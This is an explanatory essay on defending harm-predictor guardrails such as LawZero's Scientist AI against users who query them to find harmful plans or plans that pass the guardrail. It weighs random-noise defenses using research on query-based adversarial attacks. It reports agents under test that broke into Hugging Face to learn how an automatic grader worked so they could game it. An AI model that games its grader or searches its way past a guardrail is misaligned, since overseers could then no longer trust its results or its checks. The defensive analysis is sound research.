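# Random noise and deliberately altered predictions as defenses against using a harm predictor to search for harmful plans

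## The harm predictor and the two ways of searching with it

A harm predictor is a model that estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to a specified harm, without choosing any actions itself. Its designers mostly want to use it to check other AI systems. For example, an AI agent, a program that plans and takes steps toward a goal with little supervision, might propose running a command on a company's servers. The harm predictor estimates the probability that the command will cause damage, and a guardrail blocks the command if that probability reaches a set threshold. The model can also answer people's questions, in which case the guardrail withholds answers that would be dangerous to share.

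An accurate harm predictor is also useful to people who want to cause harm. A malicious user with access to it can describe a plan, read the prediction, change the plan and ask again, without buying ingredients or touching a real target. One defense adds random noise to the predictions to hide small differences between plans. Another deliberately alters the predictions to steer the search toward useless plans. Both also impair legitimate safety checks, which rely on the same predictions, so a defense is worthwhile only if it hinders the search more than the checks. Most of the evidence about these defenses comes from related problems (fooling image classifiers, copying commercial models and evading watermark detectors) and applies only partly to harm predictors.

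### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for a harm predictor, which the Montréal nonprofit LawZero is developing under its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the idea without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worried that AI agents could come to deceive people or resist control, so they proposed a system that only explains observations and answers questions. Besides helping scientists and AI safety researchers, the system would check the actions an agent intends to take. It would compute the probability that an action causes various harms, then allow or block the action depending on how much risk people will accept. They wanted the checker to have no goals because a checker with goals might let a bad action pass for its own reasons.

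Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the design a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central component is the Predictor, $Q$, which takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. The statement could be that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day in 2030, or that a certain software change will take down a hospital's records. $Q$ is trained towards the Bayesian posterior, which is found by starting with a broad spread of belief over possible explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that account better for the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for questions in ordinary language, so $Q$ approximates it.

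The Predictor's training differs from a chatbot's in two ways. Its data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. And nothing in training rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor disinterested. This is a drawback when it comes to misuse, because by the standard the Predictor was built to meet, a correct answer is equally good whether it goes to a poisoner or a toxicologist.

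Protection against the poisoner therefore has to come from the ordinary code around the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the surrounding system compares these estimates with preset thresholds. It can then allow the patch, require further checks, pass the decision to a person, or return the plan to the agent for revision.

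### The guardrail rule

The 2026 rule measures harm in log-odds. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds, also written $\operatorname{logit} p$, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 1 percent has log-odds of about −4.6, and 0.1 percent has log-odds of about −6.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 2.7 percent and a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent.

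Log-odds suit rare disasters because they give more weight to a change in a small probability than to an equal change near 50 percent. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent is a tenfold increase in danger and adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50 to 50.9 percent, also 0.9 percentage points, adds less than 0.04.

Before deployment the designers name a harmful event $H$. When a question comes in, the Predictor first works out its answer $q$. The system then asks the Predictor about $H$ twice, once supposing that it releases $q$ and once supposing that it withholds it, and takes the difference:

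$$\Delta = \big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold } q)\big]_+$$

Here $c$ is the context, which may include earlier questions, and the bracket with the plus sign sets negative differences to zero. If $\Delta$ is at least the threshold $\alpha$, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". Otherwise it returns $q$.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user submits the statement that certain unnamed steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55 percent chance that the steps will work and a 30 percent chance that releasing the 55 percent figure would lead to one of the harms on the designers' list, so the user gets "no prediction". The rule counts only the danger that releasing the answer adds, and LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm if the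 answer stays hidden. If that probability were 1 percent, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.85, an increase of about 3.7, which would exceed any sensible threshold. If it were 29 percent, say because the user already had the recipe from somewhere else, the increase would be about 0.05 and the rule would probably allow the answer.

That makes sense where silence is safe, which Bengio and colleagues say they assume. Where doing nothing is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a cautious default for the agent to fall back on. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish $\alpha$, which applies to each answer separately, from a second limit on the added harm of the whole run of answers, since answers that each pass may still be harmful together.

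### What the safety argument leaves out

The central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of $H$ above the limit for the whole run even with the guardrail in place. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training starts, among Predictors that fit the training target about equally well. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm would take many false "safe" judgments that fit together, and nothing in training pushes toward such a pattern. As an illustration, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could cause serious harm only if the Predictor wrongly cleared 100 outputs for each of 100 users. If each error occurred in one Predictor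 in a hundred, independently of the others, the share of Predictors making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this calculation as a heuristic, and the theorem does not assume independence.

The argument covers only hidden goals that arise inside the Predictor. It explicitly excludes misuse by people who deploy an honest Predictor for harmful ends, adversarial queries, and honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, repeats that the case does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues give misuse as a reason not to deploy the Predictor without a guardrail, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it.

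These exclusions matter more in combination. The theorem makes it unlikely that training will arrange the Predictor's errors into a harmful pattern, but a user can assemble such a pattern by asking thousands of questions and keeping the ones that the Predictor gets wrong. The tiny number in the chatbot example doesn't apply to that user, because it covers only errors that nobody searched for.

The accuracy results have a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues show that, assuming training converges, confident mistakes become rare as computing power grows. But this rarity is an average over the questions the system meets in use, and they note that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some unusual ones. The result doesn't cover attackers' questions unless that average includes them. If it does, the convergence assumption has to hold even on questions chosen to break it,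 which is a strong requirement.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this point more generally about hypothetical future AI agents that surpass people in virtually every kind of thinking. An agent that reliably does what its users want is safer in one respect, but it is also more useful to users who want something terrible. Their argument is about systems that pursue goals, which the Predictor is not supposed to do. The same tension still applies to the Predictor, because a malicious user can learn more from it as its predictions become more accurate.

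The guardrail is meant to limit this, but a user can still learn something from a withheld answer. The system returns "no prediction" only when the estimated increase in harm reaches $\alpha$, so anyone who knows this rule can infer that, by the Predictor's estimate, the answer would multiply the odds of harm by at least $e^{\alpha}$. In the toxin case, the user could reasonably conclude that the steps were not nonsense, since learning that a recipe is hopeless would seldom bring anyone much closer to a poison. The inference is uncertain because a system with a cautious threshold also withholds answers to harmless questions, and the user cannot tell how far the estimate exceeded the threshold.

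The rule handles this leak oddly because its baseline is the withheld answer. If the symbol itself helps a poisoner, the estimated harm of withholding goes up, the difference between the two cases shrinks, and releasing the answer looks less bad. The limit on the whole run of answers does better because its baseline is a system that withholds everything, and a system that always returns the same symbol reveals nothing. However, Bengio and colleagues assume that an honest Predictor behind its guardrail would respect that limit, and they say that anyone deploying one must check this assumption in their case.

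### Searching with the predictor

Somebody who uses a harm predictor to find a plan proposes one or more candidates, queries the predictor about each, compares the answers, revises the most promising candidate to get the next batch, and repeats the process. The proposals can come from a person, random changes or another AI model. The search works only if the predictor's answers show which of two plans is closer to the goal.

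How much the user learns from the predictor depends on what the system shows. A score is the predicted number, so the user can rank any two plans by their scores, even if both are far from the threshold. A verdict is only "allowed" or "blocked", so it distinguishes two plans only when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Searching with verdicts is therefore slower but can still work. The 2026 rule combines the two by showing scores on one side of the threshold and a blank on the other.

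In harm-seeking search, the user doesn't know which plans would cause harm and uses the predictor to find plans that it correctly rates as likely to do so. A well-known case comes from drug discovery. It began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), and Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) described the results in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. According to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the group took a model that proposes new medicines and normally penalises predicted toxicity, and changed its scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the system generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity than those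 agents. The group published the result as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

The case shows how easily a safety tool can become a tool for finding harmful things. The toxicity predictor was meant to keep medicines safe, and essentially a change of sign made it serve the opposite purpose. The case is weaker evidence in other respects. Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so it is unknown how many would have been as toxic as predicted. A search that keeps the highest scores also keeps the predictor's overestimates, so some of the top candidates may well have been harmless. The group also ran the model itself, with no guardrail, noise or query limit. Somebody outside LawZero who queried Scientist AI through an interface would find the search harder. Finding a toxic molecule on a computer is also far short of causing a harmful event, which is what a harm predictor estimates.

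In guardrail-passing search, the user instead looks for harmful plans that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, usually because they want an AI agent to carry out the plan and the guardrail would otherwise block it. The user has to know from another source that the plan is harmful, since the predictor will rate it as safe. A natural starting point is a plan already known to work. The user then varies how the plan is put together or described, and succeeds if the score drops while the plan remains harmful.

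Harm-seeking search relies on the predictor's correct predictions and guardrail-passing search relies on its errors, so a more accurate predictor helps the first and hinders the second. A perfect predictor would leave guardrail-passing search nothing to exploit, but it would be the best possible guide for harm-seeking search, which would be limited only by what the guardrail withholds. LawZero therefore cannot count on better training to remove the whole problem, and a defense that works well against one kind of search may do little against the other.

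There is a more direct way to make guardrail-passing search harder, which is to have the guardrail use a cautious upper bound on harm in place of a best estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* supplies such bounds. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set of theories about the world, one of which, $i^*$, is true. The weaker of its bounds says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

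$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \;\le\; \sup_{i}\ \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the weight that the true theory had before any data came in. In words: for each theory, multiply its current weight by the harm it predicts, take the largest product, and scale it up. When the bound holds, it holds for every action at once. A user who tries a million variations still won't find one whose true risk is higher than the bound.

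The scaling factor can make the bound useless. With $\delta$ at 5 percent and a starting weight of 1 percent for the true theory, the factor is 2,000. If the leading theory has nearly all the weight and puts the risk of harm from an action at one in a thousand, the bound on the probability of harm is about 2, and a guardrail that used it would block almost every action. The proof also requires the true theory to be in the set and the weights to be exact. A trained network only approximates the weights, and the search selects for approximation errors.

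Honest users also go through this loop of proposing a plan, getting a judgment and revising. In the system that Lu and Bengio describe, an agent that is asked for a revised plan may repeat these steps several times. If it continues until a plan passes, that plan has been selected for a low score. Some of the drop in score will come from the plan becoming safer, and some may come from the predictor's error, even if nobody involved means any harm.

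Agents may also try to learn how their checker works. Lu and Bengio describe a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers of a cybersecurity test, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader judged results, so that they could make their own look legitimate. The grader in fact checked only whether the final answer was correct. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident involved no harm predictor, and the agents were not querying a guardrail for scores, but it suggests that a large group of cooperating programs could search for harmful plans as easily as one person could.

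### Where noise can enter

A system that wants to blur its answers can add randomness at four places between the question and the reply:

1. The query. The system makes random changes to the description of the plan, for example by rewording it, and has the predictor score the changed version.
2. The model's computation. The same query takes a partly random path through the model. Scientist AI may already have a little of this, because in its slower mode the Predictor averages over a small random sample of explanatory statements, and two samples need not give the same average.
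3. The released score. The predictor computes its number and the guardrail checks it as usual, and the system adds noise only to the number that the user sees.
4. The verdict. The system sometimes turns "allowed" into "blocked" or the reverse, or shifts the threshold a little at random each time.

Where the noise is added determines who is affected. Noise in the query or the computation affects the guardrail as well as the user, so it can let a dangerous action through. Noise in the released score doesn't change the guardrail's decision, but the score is no longer the Predictor's honest estimate, and the purpose of the design is honesty. Noise in the verdict directly causes wrong decisions, at a rate the operator sets.

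Bengio and colleagues also mention controlled noise during training, which they think might keep the process from drifting toward dangerous Predictors by accident. They leave its effect as an open question, and this noise does not affect what a user can learn from a finished Predictor's answers.

### A running example

Suppose, for example, a user has a large batch of candidate plans, and each plan has a true score, which is the log-odds of harm that the predictor would output without noise. The true scores have a standard deviation of 1. Standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two.

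If the average plan has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, two thirds of the plans have a chance between about 0.4 and 2.7 percent, and roughly one plan in 44 has a chance above 6.9 percent. A harm-seeking user wants those few high-scoring plans. A guardrail-passing user's plans are all harmful whatever their scores, so that user wants the ones with the lowest scores.

Now the system adds a random amount to each score it releases. The noise level, written $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of that random amount, and in the example it is 0.5. A plan with a true score of 1 percent will then show up somewhere between 0.6 and 1.6 percent about two times in three, and further off the rest of the time. What this does to a verdict depends on the plan's margin, the distance between its true score and the guardrail's threshold. (The 2026 rule sets its threshold on the increase in log-odds, but if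 the risk with the answer withheld is the same for every plan, the increase and the score go up and down together.)

The figures keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe a real system. With these figures, the noise is half as wide as the differences it has to hide.

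## How random noise disturbs a single search step

Whether noise of that size slows a search depends on which score differences the user has to detect. A user who improves one plan gradually has to know whether each small change raised or lowered the score. In local search, the simplest such method, the user makes a random change and keeps it only if the score moves the right way. Gradient estimation also uses the size of the difference. The user divides the change in score by the size of the edit to get a slope, repeats this for many random edits and combines the slopes into a direction to move in. A user can instead write many different plans, score them all and keep the best one, which requires only a rough ranking.

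### Comparing two plans

Suppose plan A has a higher true score than plan B by an amount $D$. The system adds fresh, bell-shaped noise to both scores, drawing a new random amount for every query. The user then sees $D$ plus the difference between two random amounts. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent amounts add up, so this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The user puts the plans in the wrong order when the noise outweighs $D$, and the chance of that is

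$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Psychologists use the same model for how people judge which of two things is greater, as Jamieson, Nowak and Recht note in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012). With the running example's noise level of 0.5, it gives these figures:

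| Difference in log-odds, $D$ | Example | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% against 1.1% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1% against 1.6% | 24% |
| 1 | 1% against 2.7% | 8% |
| 2 | 1% against 6.9% | 0.2% |

A local search can still make progress when its comparisons are only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose each random edit is equally likely to raise or lower the true score by 0.1, and the user scores both versions again every time. Without noise, the search keeps every improvement and gains 0.05 per edit on average. A harm-seeking user needs about 40 edits to raise the score by 2, which moves the chance of harm from 1 percent to 6.9 percent. With noise, the search keeps 56 percent of the improvements and 44 percent of the edits that lower the score. The average gain falls to 0.0056 per edit, and the same increase takes about 356 edits.

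If each edit moves the score by 0.5, the climb takes 8 edits without noise and about 15 with it. For small edits, the average gain is roughly $D^2/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, so halving the edit size cuts this gain to a quarter, whereas without noise it would cut it only to half. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of large edits, because a big random change to a good plan is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Still, a user who can find large edits that work avoids most of the delay from noise.

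### Picking the best of many plans

The user who scores $N$ different plans and keeps the top one loses much less. In the running example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the noisy scores the user sees have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Let $m_N$ be the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.51 for $N = 100$. The highest score the user sees is then, on average, $m_N\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ above the score of the average plan.

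Part of that score is luck. Among plans that display a given score, the true score is on average the displayed score divided by $1+\sigma^2$. The true score of the chosen plan therefore averages

$$\frac{m_N\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

With a noise level of 0.5, the user keeps 89 percent of the gain, and the chosen plan's expected score falls from 2.51 to 2.24. If the average plan has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, the chosen plan's chance falls from about 11 percent to 8.7 percent. The user does about as well as someone who scored 50 plans without noise, and could make up the loss by scoring about 240 plans instead of 100. An AI model can easily write the extra 140. Halving the gain would require a noise level of about 1.7, and honest users would then also often see a score of 0.2 or 5 percent for a plan whose true score is 1 percent.

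The same arithmetic applies to a user who wants the lowest score in order to pass a guardrail. In both cases, the user keeps a share $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ of the gain, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, so the user keeps more when the plans are more varied. For 100 near-copies of one plan, with $s = 0.1$, that share is 20 percent, and the selected plan's expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Noise therefore hinders fine adjustment of one plan far more than a coarse choice among different plans.

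Coarse selection has diminishing returns, however. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the expected best score only from 2.51 to 3.85, even without noise. A user who wants a higher score has to refine the best plans, and noise interferes with that refinement. This argument assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve. If one plan in the batch is far more dangerous than the rest, noise of this size will hardly hide it.

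### Random Noise Defense

Research on image classifiers has produced a more detailed theory of how noise affects fine adjustment. In a typical attack, someone takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters its pixels a little at a time until the label is wrong. The attacker limits the total change so that the picture still looks the same to a person, much as a user trying to get a harmful plan past a guardrail has to keep the plan harmful.

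Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defense that adds fresh noise to the pixels of every picture before the classifier sees it. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so that the attack succeeds once $f$ drops below zero. The attacker wants the slope of $f$ in a random direction $u$, and takes a step of size $\mu$ in that direction. The defender adds noise of size $\nu$, so the attacker's estimate becomes

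$$g_{\mu,\nu}(x) = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two separate draws of standard bell-shaped noise. Without the defense, the top of the fraction would contain only the effect of the step. Now it also contains the effect of two unrelated draws, and dividing by a small $\mu$ magnifies them.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) gives a single-variable example of how much noise can distort a search step. The attacker asks about the points 1.000 and 1.001, and the defender randomly adds 0.08 to the first and subtracts 0.03 from the second. The model therefore evaluates 1.080 and 0.971, a much larger step down instead of the tiny step up the attacker intended. If $f$ is a straight line, the estimated slope is 109 times as steep as the true slope and has the wrong sign. If the attacker had moved by 1 instead of 0.001,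 the same noise would have made the estimate only 11 percent too low.

Qin and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this intuition into a bound for gradient estimation. It assumes that $f$ never changes faster than a rate $L_0$. Let $d$ be the number of pixel values, $R$ the size of the allowed change and $Q+1$ the number of steps in the attack. The bound is

$$\frac{1}{Q+1}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L_0^{5/2}R^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{(Q+1)^{1/2}\,\epsilon^{1/2}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)$$

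Here $f_{\mu,\nu}$ is $f$ averaged over both the attacker's and the defender's random changes, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker's part of the averaging may distort it. The left side is the average squared slope at the points the attack visits, which approaches zero as the attack settles. On the right, the defender's noise appears only as a ratio to the attacker's step. The corresponding bound on the number of queries grows with the square of the last bracket. This bound is about 6 times as large as it is without noise when the noise equals the step, and about 229 times as large when the noise is ten times the step.

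Their Theorem 3 covers local search. If a step truly changes the score by $h(x) = f(x+\mu u)-f(x)$, the chance that noise reverses the sign of the change satisfies

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \;\le\; \frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h(x)|}$$

Qin and colleagues argue that this chance also rises with $\nu/\mu$, since a larger step usually changes the score more. They conclude that the defender's noise should be larger than the attacker's step.

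### What the bounds prove

Both theorems give upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove that the attack is slower. A search guaranteed to finish within 100 queries without noise and within 600 with it might still finish in 50 either way. Theorem 1 also measures how flat the slope has become, not whether the attack has succeeded. An attack can succeed by pushing $f$ below zero long before the slope flattens out, and it can fail by settling at a flat point where the label is still correct.

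Theorem 3 is uninformative under the conditions that Qin and colleagues recommend. They approximate the change in score as $L_0\mu\|u\|$, where $\|u\|$ is about $\sqrt{d}$ for a random Gaussian direction. Substituting this into the bound gives roughly $2\nu/\mu$, which reaches 1 once the noise is half as large as the step. The bound is then useless, because no probability can exceed 1 anyway. A random direction normally changes the score by much less than the approximation assumes, so the actual bound is even looser.

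The ratio nevertheless matters, for a reason that a simpler calculation makes clear. Suppose $f$ is close to a straight line over the distances involved. The effect of a random step then has a standard deviation of $\mu$ times the slope, while the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$ times the slope. The slope cancels, and averaging the misordering formula over random steps gives

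$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right)$$

The chance that noise makes a search step wrong is about 4 percent when the noise is a tenth the size of the step, 30 percent when they are equal and 48 percent when the noise is ten times the step. It never exceeds 50 percent, because a search that is wrong half the time is moving at random.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, derived an expression of the same form for noise added inside the model's computation. Their expression has an additional factor for how strongly the score responds to the model's internal features relative to the pixels. This factor tended to grow as the picture moved toward a wrong label, so the same noise gave more protection later in an attack. They also note that the protection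 levels off as the noise increases.

A high error rate per step still doesn't fix the total number of queries, since the attacker may have a better way to search. Only a lower bound that holds for every possible search can rule this out. Jamieson and colleagues proved one for an easier problem, finding the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function of $n$ variables. The searcher may ask for the function's value at $T$ points, and each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Whatever method the searcher uses, there is some function of this kind on which the expected error, once $T$ is large, is at least

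$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}}$$

where the constant $c$ does not depend on $n$ or $T$. Getting the error down to $\epsilon$ therefore takes at least $c^2 n\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ queries on such a function, and doubling the noise level quadruples that number. Without noise, methods that see only values can converge nearly as fast as methods that see slopes. This is better evidence than the upper bounds that noise can force a searcher to ask more questions.

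The bound applies only loosely to a harm predictor. It concerns the hardest function in a family, and a particular predictor may be much easier to search. It also assumes bowl-shaped functions, which have one lowest point, while a predictor's scores may have many peaks and valleys. Finally, it applies to finding the optimum precisely, and a malicious user may be content with any plan that is dangerous enough.

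The size of the region that the searcher may explore also affects how quickly the error can shrink. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, noted that Jamieson and colleagues' proof uses a region that shrinks as the number of queries $T$ grows, so the searcher cannot probe far from the lowest point. In a region of fixed size, a searcher facing a quadratic function (the simplest kind of bowl) can probe farther out and reduce the error in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the lowest point is a small distance $\delta$ either to the left or to the right of zero. Near the lowest points, the two possible functions differ by only about $\delta^2$, but farther out they differ by about $\delta$, which is easier to detect through noise.

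Shamir then constructed bowl-shaped functions on which this trick fails, because the two possibilities differ by about $\delta^2$ everywhere. No method can make the error shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ on these functions. For both kinds of function, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows at least with the square of the number of variables, so a plan with ten times as many adjustable details would take at least a hundred times as many queries. The constants in the proofs are too small to predict how many queries a real search would take, but the results suggest that large steps overcome noise only if distant scores provide information about nearby ones.

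Hiding the numerical scores would add little protection. Jamieson and colleagues also constructed a search that uses only comparisons of which of two points has the better score. With bell-shaped noise, its error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the number of queries $T$, although it may need more queries when the number of variables $n$ is large. If the comparisons are instead wrong at a fixed rate, however close the two points are, the error can shrink much faster, roughly exponentially in $\sqrt{T/n}$. This suggests that flipping verdicts at a fixed random rate would be a weak defense, though the parallel is imperfect because a verdict compares a plan with the threshold, not with another plan.

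### Experiments with larger steps

Qin and colleagues tested attacks with different step sizes on pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. One attack, Natural Evolutionary Strategies (NES), estimates the slope from many random probes around the current picture. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per picture.

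With very small steps, even slight noise stopped many of the attacks. But on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the noise and the step were both 0.01. In the straight-line calculation above, nearly a third of single comparisons would be wrong at that ratio of noise to step. NES tolerates these errors because it combines many probes before it moves, so the errors partly cancel. A high error rate in single comparisons may therefore do little to stop a whole search.

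A step can also be too large. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1 to 22.8 percent, and that of Bandit, another gradient-estimation attack, from 5.0 to 25.7 percent. The slope of the classifier's score changes over long distances, so a slope measured across a large step may point the wrong way at the current picture. An attacker needs a step that is large compared with the noise but small compared with the distance over which the slope changes. The defender tries to add enough noise that no such step exists, but no more than honest users will tolerate.

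Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 1,000 queries. They used enough pixel noise to lower the ordinary accuracy of the image classifier VGG19 by about 2 percentage points. After the NES attack, the defended classifier still labelled 93.4 percent of pictures correctly when the attack used steps of 0.001. This fell to 88.0 percent with steps of 0.1 and rose to 93.6 percent with steps of 0.2. The differences are small, and NES was weak with so few queries, since even the undefended classifier still labelled 68.8 percent correctly.

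Their results for Square, a local search that changes square patches of the picture, don't fit the simple ratio as well. The same defense worked best against medium-sized patches, with 47.4 percent of pictures still classified correctly. It did worse against larger patches, as the theory predicts, but also against smaller ones, where accuracy fell to 30.6 percent. However, the "step size" in this attack is the size of the patch, not how strongly the pixels change, so it isn't the same quantity as the step in the formulas.

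Byun and colleagues' Small Noise Defense looks much stronger than these results suggest. It also adds noise to the pixels, which they scale from 0 to 1. They ran six attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures, with up to 20,000 queries each. Without the defense, the attacks succeeded 87.9 percent of the time on average. Noise of 0.01 cut this to 10.0 percent, and noise of 0.001 cut it to 29.5 percent. The larger amount lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than a percentage point.

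Four of their attacks, run on CIFAR-10, use only the label, not the score. Much of such a search takes place near the boundary between two labels, where the margin is small. Noise of 0.01 changed the label in about a quarter of these attacks' queries, compared with 2 percent of queries about unaltered pictures. So noise can disturb a search that uses only labels much more often than it disturbs ordinary use, provided that ordinary queries lie far from the boundary.

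The protection depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.001 cut the success rate of one label-only attack, GeoDA, from 76.5 to 12.2 percent, but that of another, HopSkipJump, only from 89.2 to 81.9 percent. Ten times as much noise cut HopSkipJump's rate to 22.7 percent. On ImageNet, the Bandit attack succeeded more often with the larger amount of noise, 16.4 percent of the time compared with 8.4.

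These success rates depend on the attacker continuing to take small steps. Byun and colleagues considered an attacker who takes larger ones but dismissed the idea, arguing that larger steps make the slope estimate less accurate. Their adaptive attack instead repeats each query several times. Qin and colleagues object that earlier work overestimated the effect of small noise by ignoring larger steps, and their CIFAR-10 result with equal noise and step size supports them. The low success rates are therefore good evidence about attacks with their usual settings, but weak evidence about an adaptive attacker who knows the noise level and chooses a step size to match.

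### Plans written in words

An image attacker has to keep the picture looking the same, and the defense becomes much less effective when larger changes are allowed. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled the allowed change from 0.05 to 0.1 for an attack called SignHunt, which also doubled its step, the share of pictures that the noisy VGG19 still labelled correctly fell from 22.7 to 1.2 percent. Some of that drop would happen without any noise, because allowing larger changes makes every attack easier. A harm-seeking user has no such limit and may replace a plan with an entirely different one. A guardrail-passing user has to keep the plan harmful but can still change its method, target or wording, which is more freedom than any image attack has.

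Pixel noise has no exact counterpart for written plans, because a defender can make a pixel 1 percent brighter but cannot change a word by 1 percent. Replacing "five grams" with "fifty grams" changes one word and may turn a harmless plan into a lethal one, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the risk unchanged. The defender's noise and the attacker's step therefore have no common unit, so the ratio $\nu/\mu$ loses its meaning.

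Rewording the query at random also protects less as the predictor improves. A good predictor should give nearly the same score to every version that keeps the meaning, so this kind of rewording adds little noise. If the rewording changes the meaning, the predictor scores a different plan from the one the user submitted. Adding noise to the released score avoids this problem, because the score is a number whatever form the query takes. The misordering and best-of-$N$ formulas then apply directly, and the user's step is the change an edit makes to the true score.

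Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, put the noise inside the model instead. Their defense, AdvFooler, adds small random amounts to the numbers that represent a text at each layer of a language model. They preferred this to randomly changing the words because its effect on the prediction is easier to control. On a collection of news articles, methods that randomly hid words or swapped in synonyms made the model's errors vary more than AdvFooler did.

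Hoang and colleagues tested attacks that first remove or mask one word at a time, recording how far the score for the correct label falls, and then replace the most important words with synonyms until the label changes. They showed that, when the internal noise is small, a word's measured importance is approximately its true importance plus bell-shaped noise, as in the running example but with words in place of plans. In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word without the defense, but "Yesterday" ranked first with the noise, so the attacker would have wasted effort on a word that hardly mattered.

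AdvFooler's effect varied considerably between tasks. When BERT, a small language model, sorted news articles by topic, AdvFooler raised its accuracy under an attack called TextFooler from 36.8 to 50.1 percent, and the attack's average number of queries rose from 317 to 701. When BERT judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, accuracy under the same attack rose from 11.9 to 49.1 percent, and the average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. Accuracy without an attack fell by less than a percentage point in both cases. One plausible reason for the difference is that the reviews are much longer, so each word has a smaller effect on the score, which noise can hide more easily.

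These experiments are the closest to a harm predictor, since they involve written text and noise inside a language model. But they concern topics and sentiment, and their attackers replace only a few words and must keep the meaning. A user who asks an AI model for a hundred different plans makes much larger changes, for which the best-of-$N$ formula predicts a much smaller loss. Hoang and colleagues also did not test an attacker who measures each word's importance several times, though they expected the average of those measurements to be close to the importance without the noise.

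## Averaging the noise away

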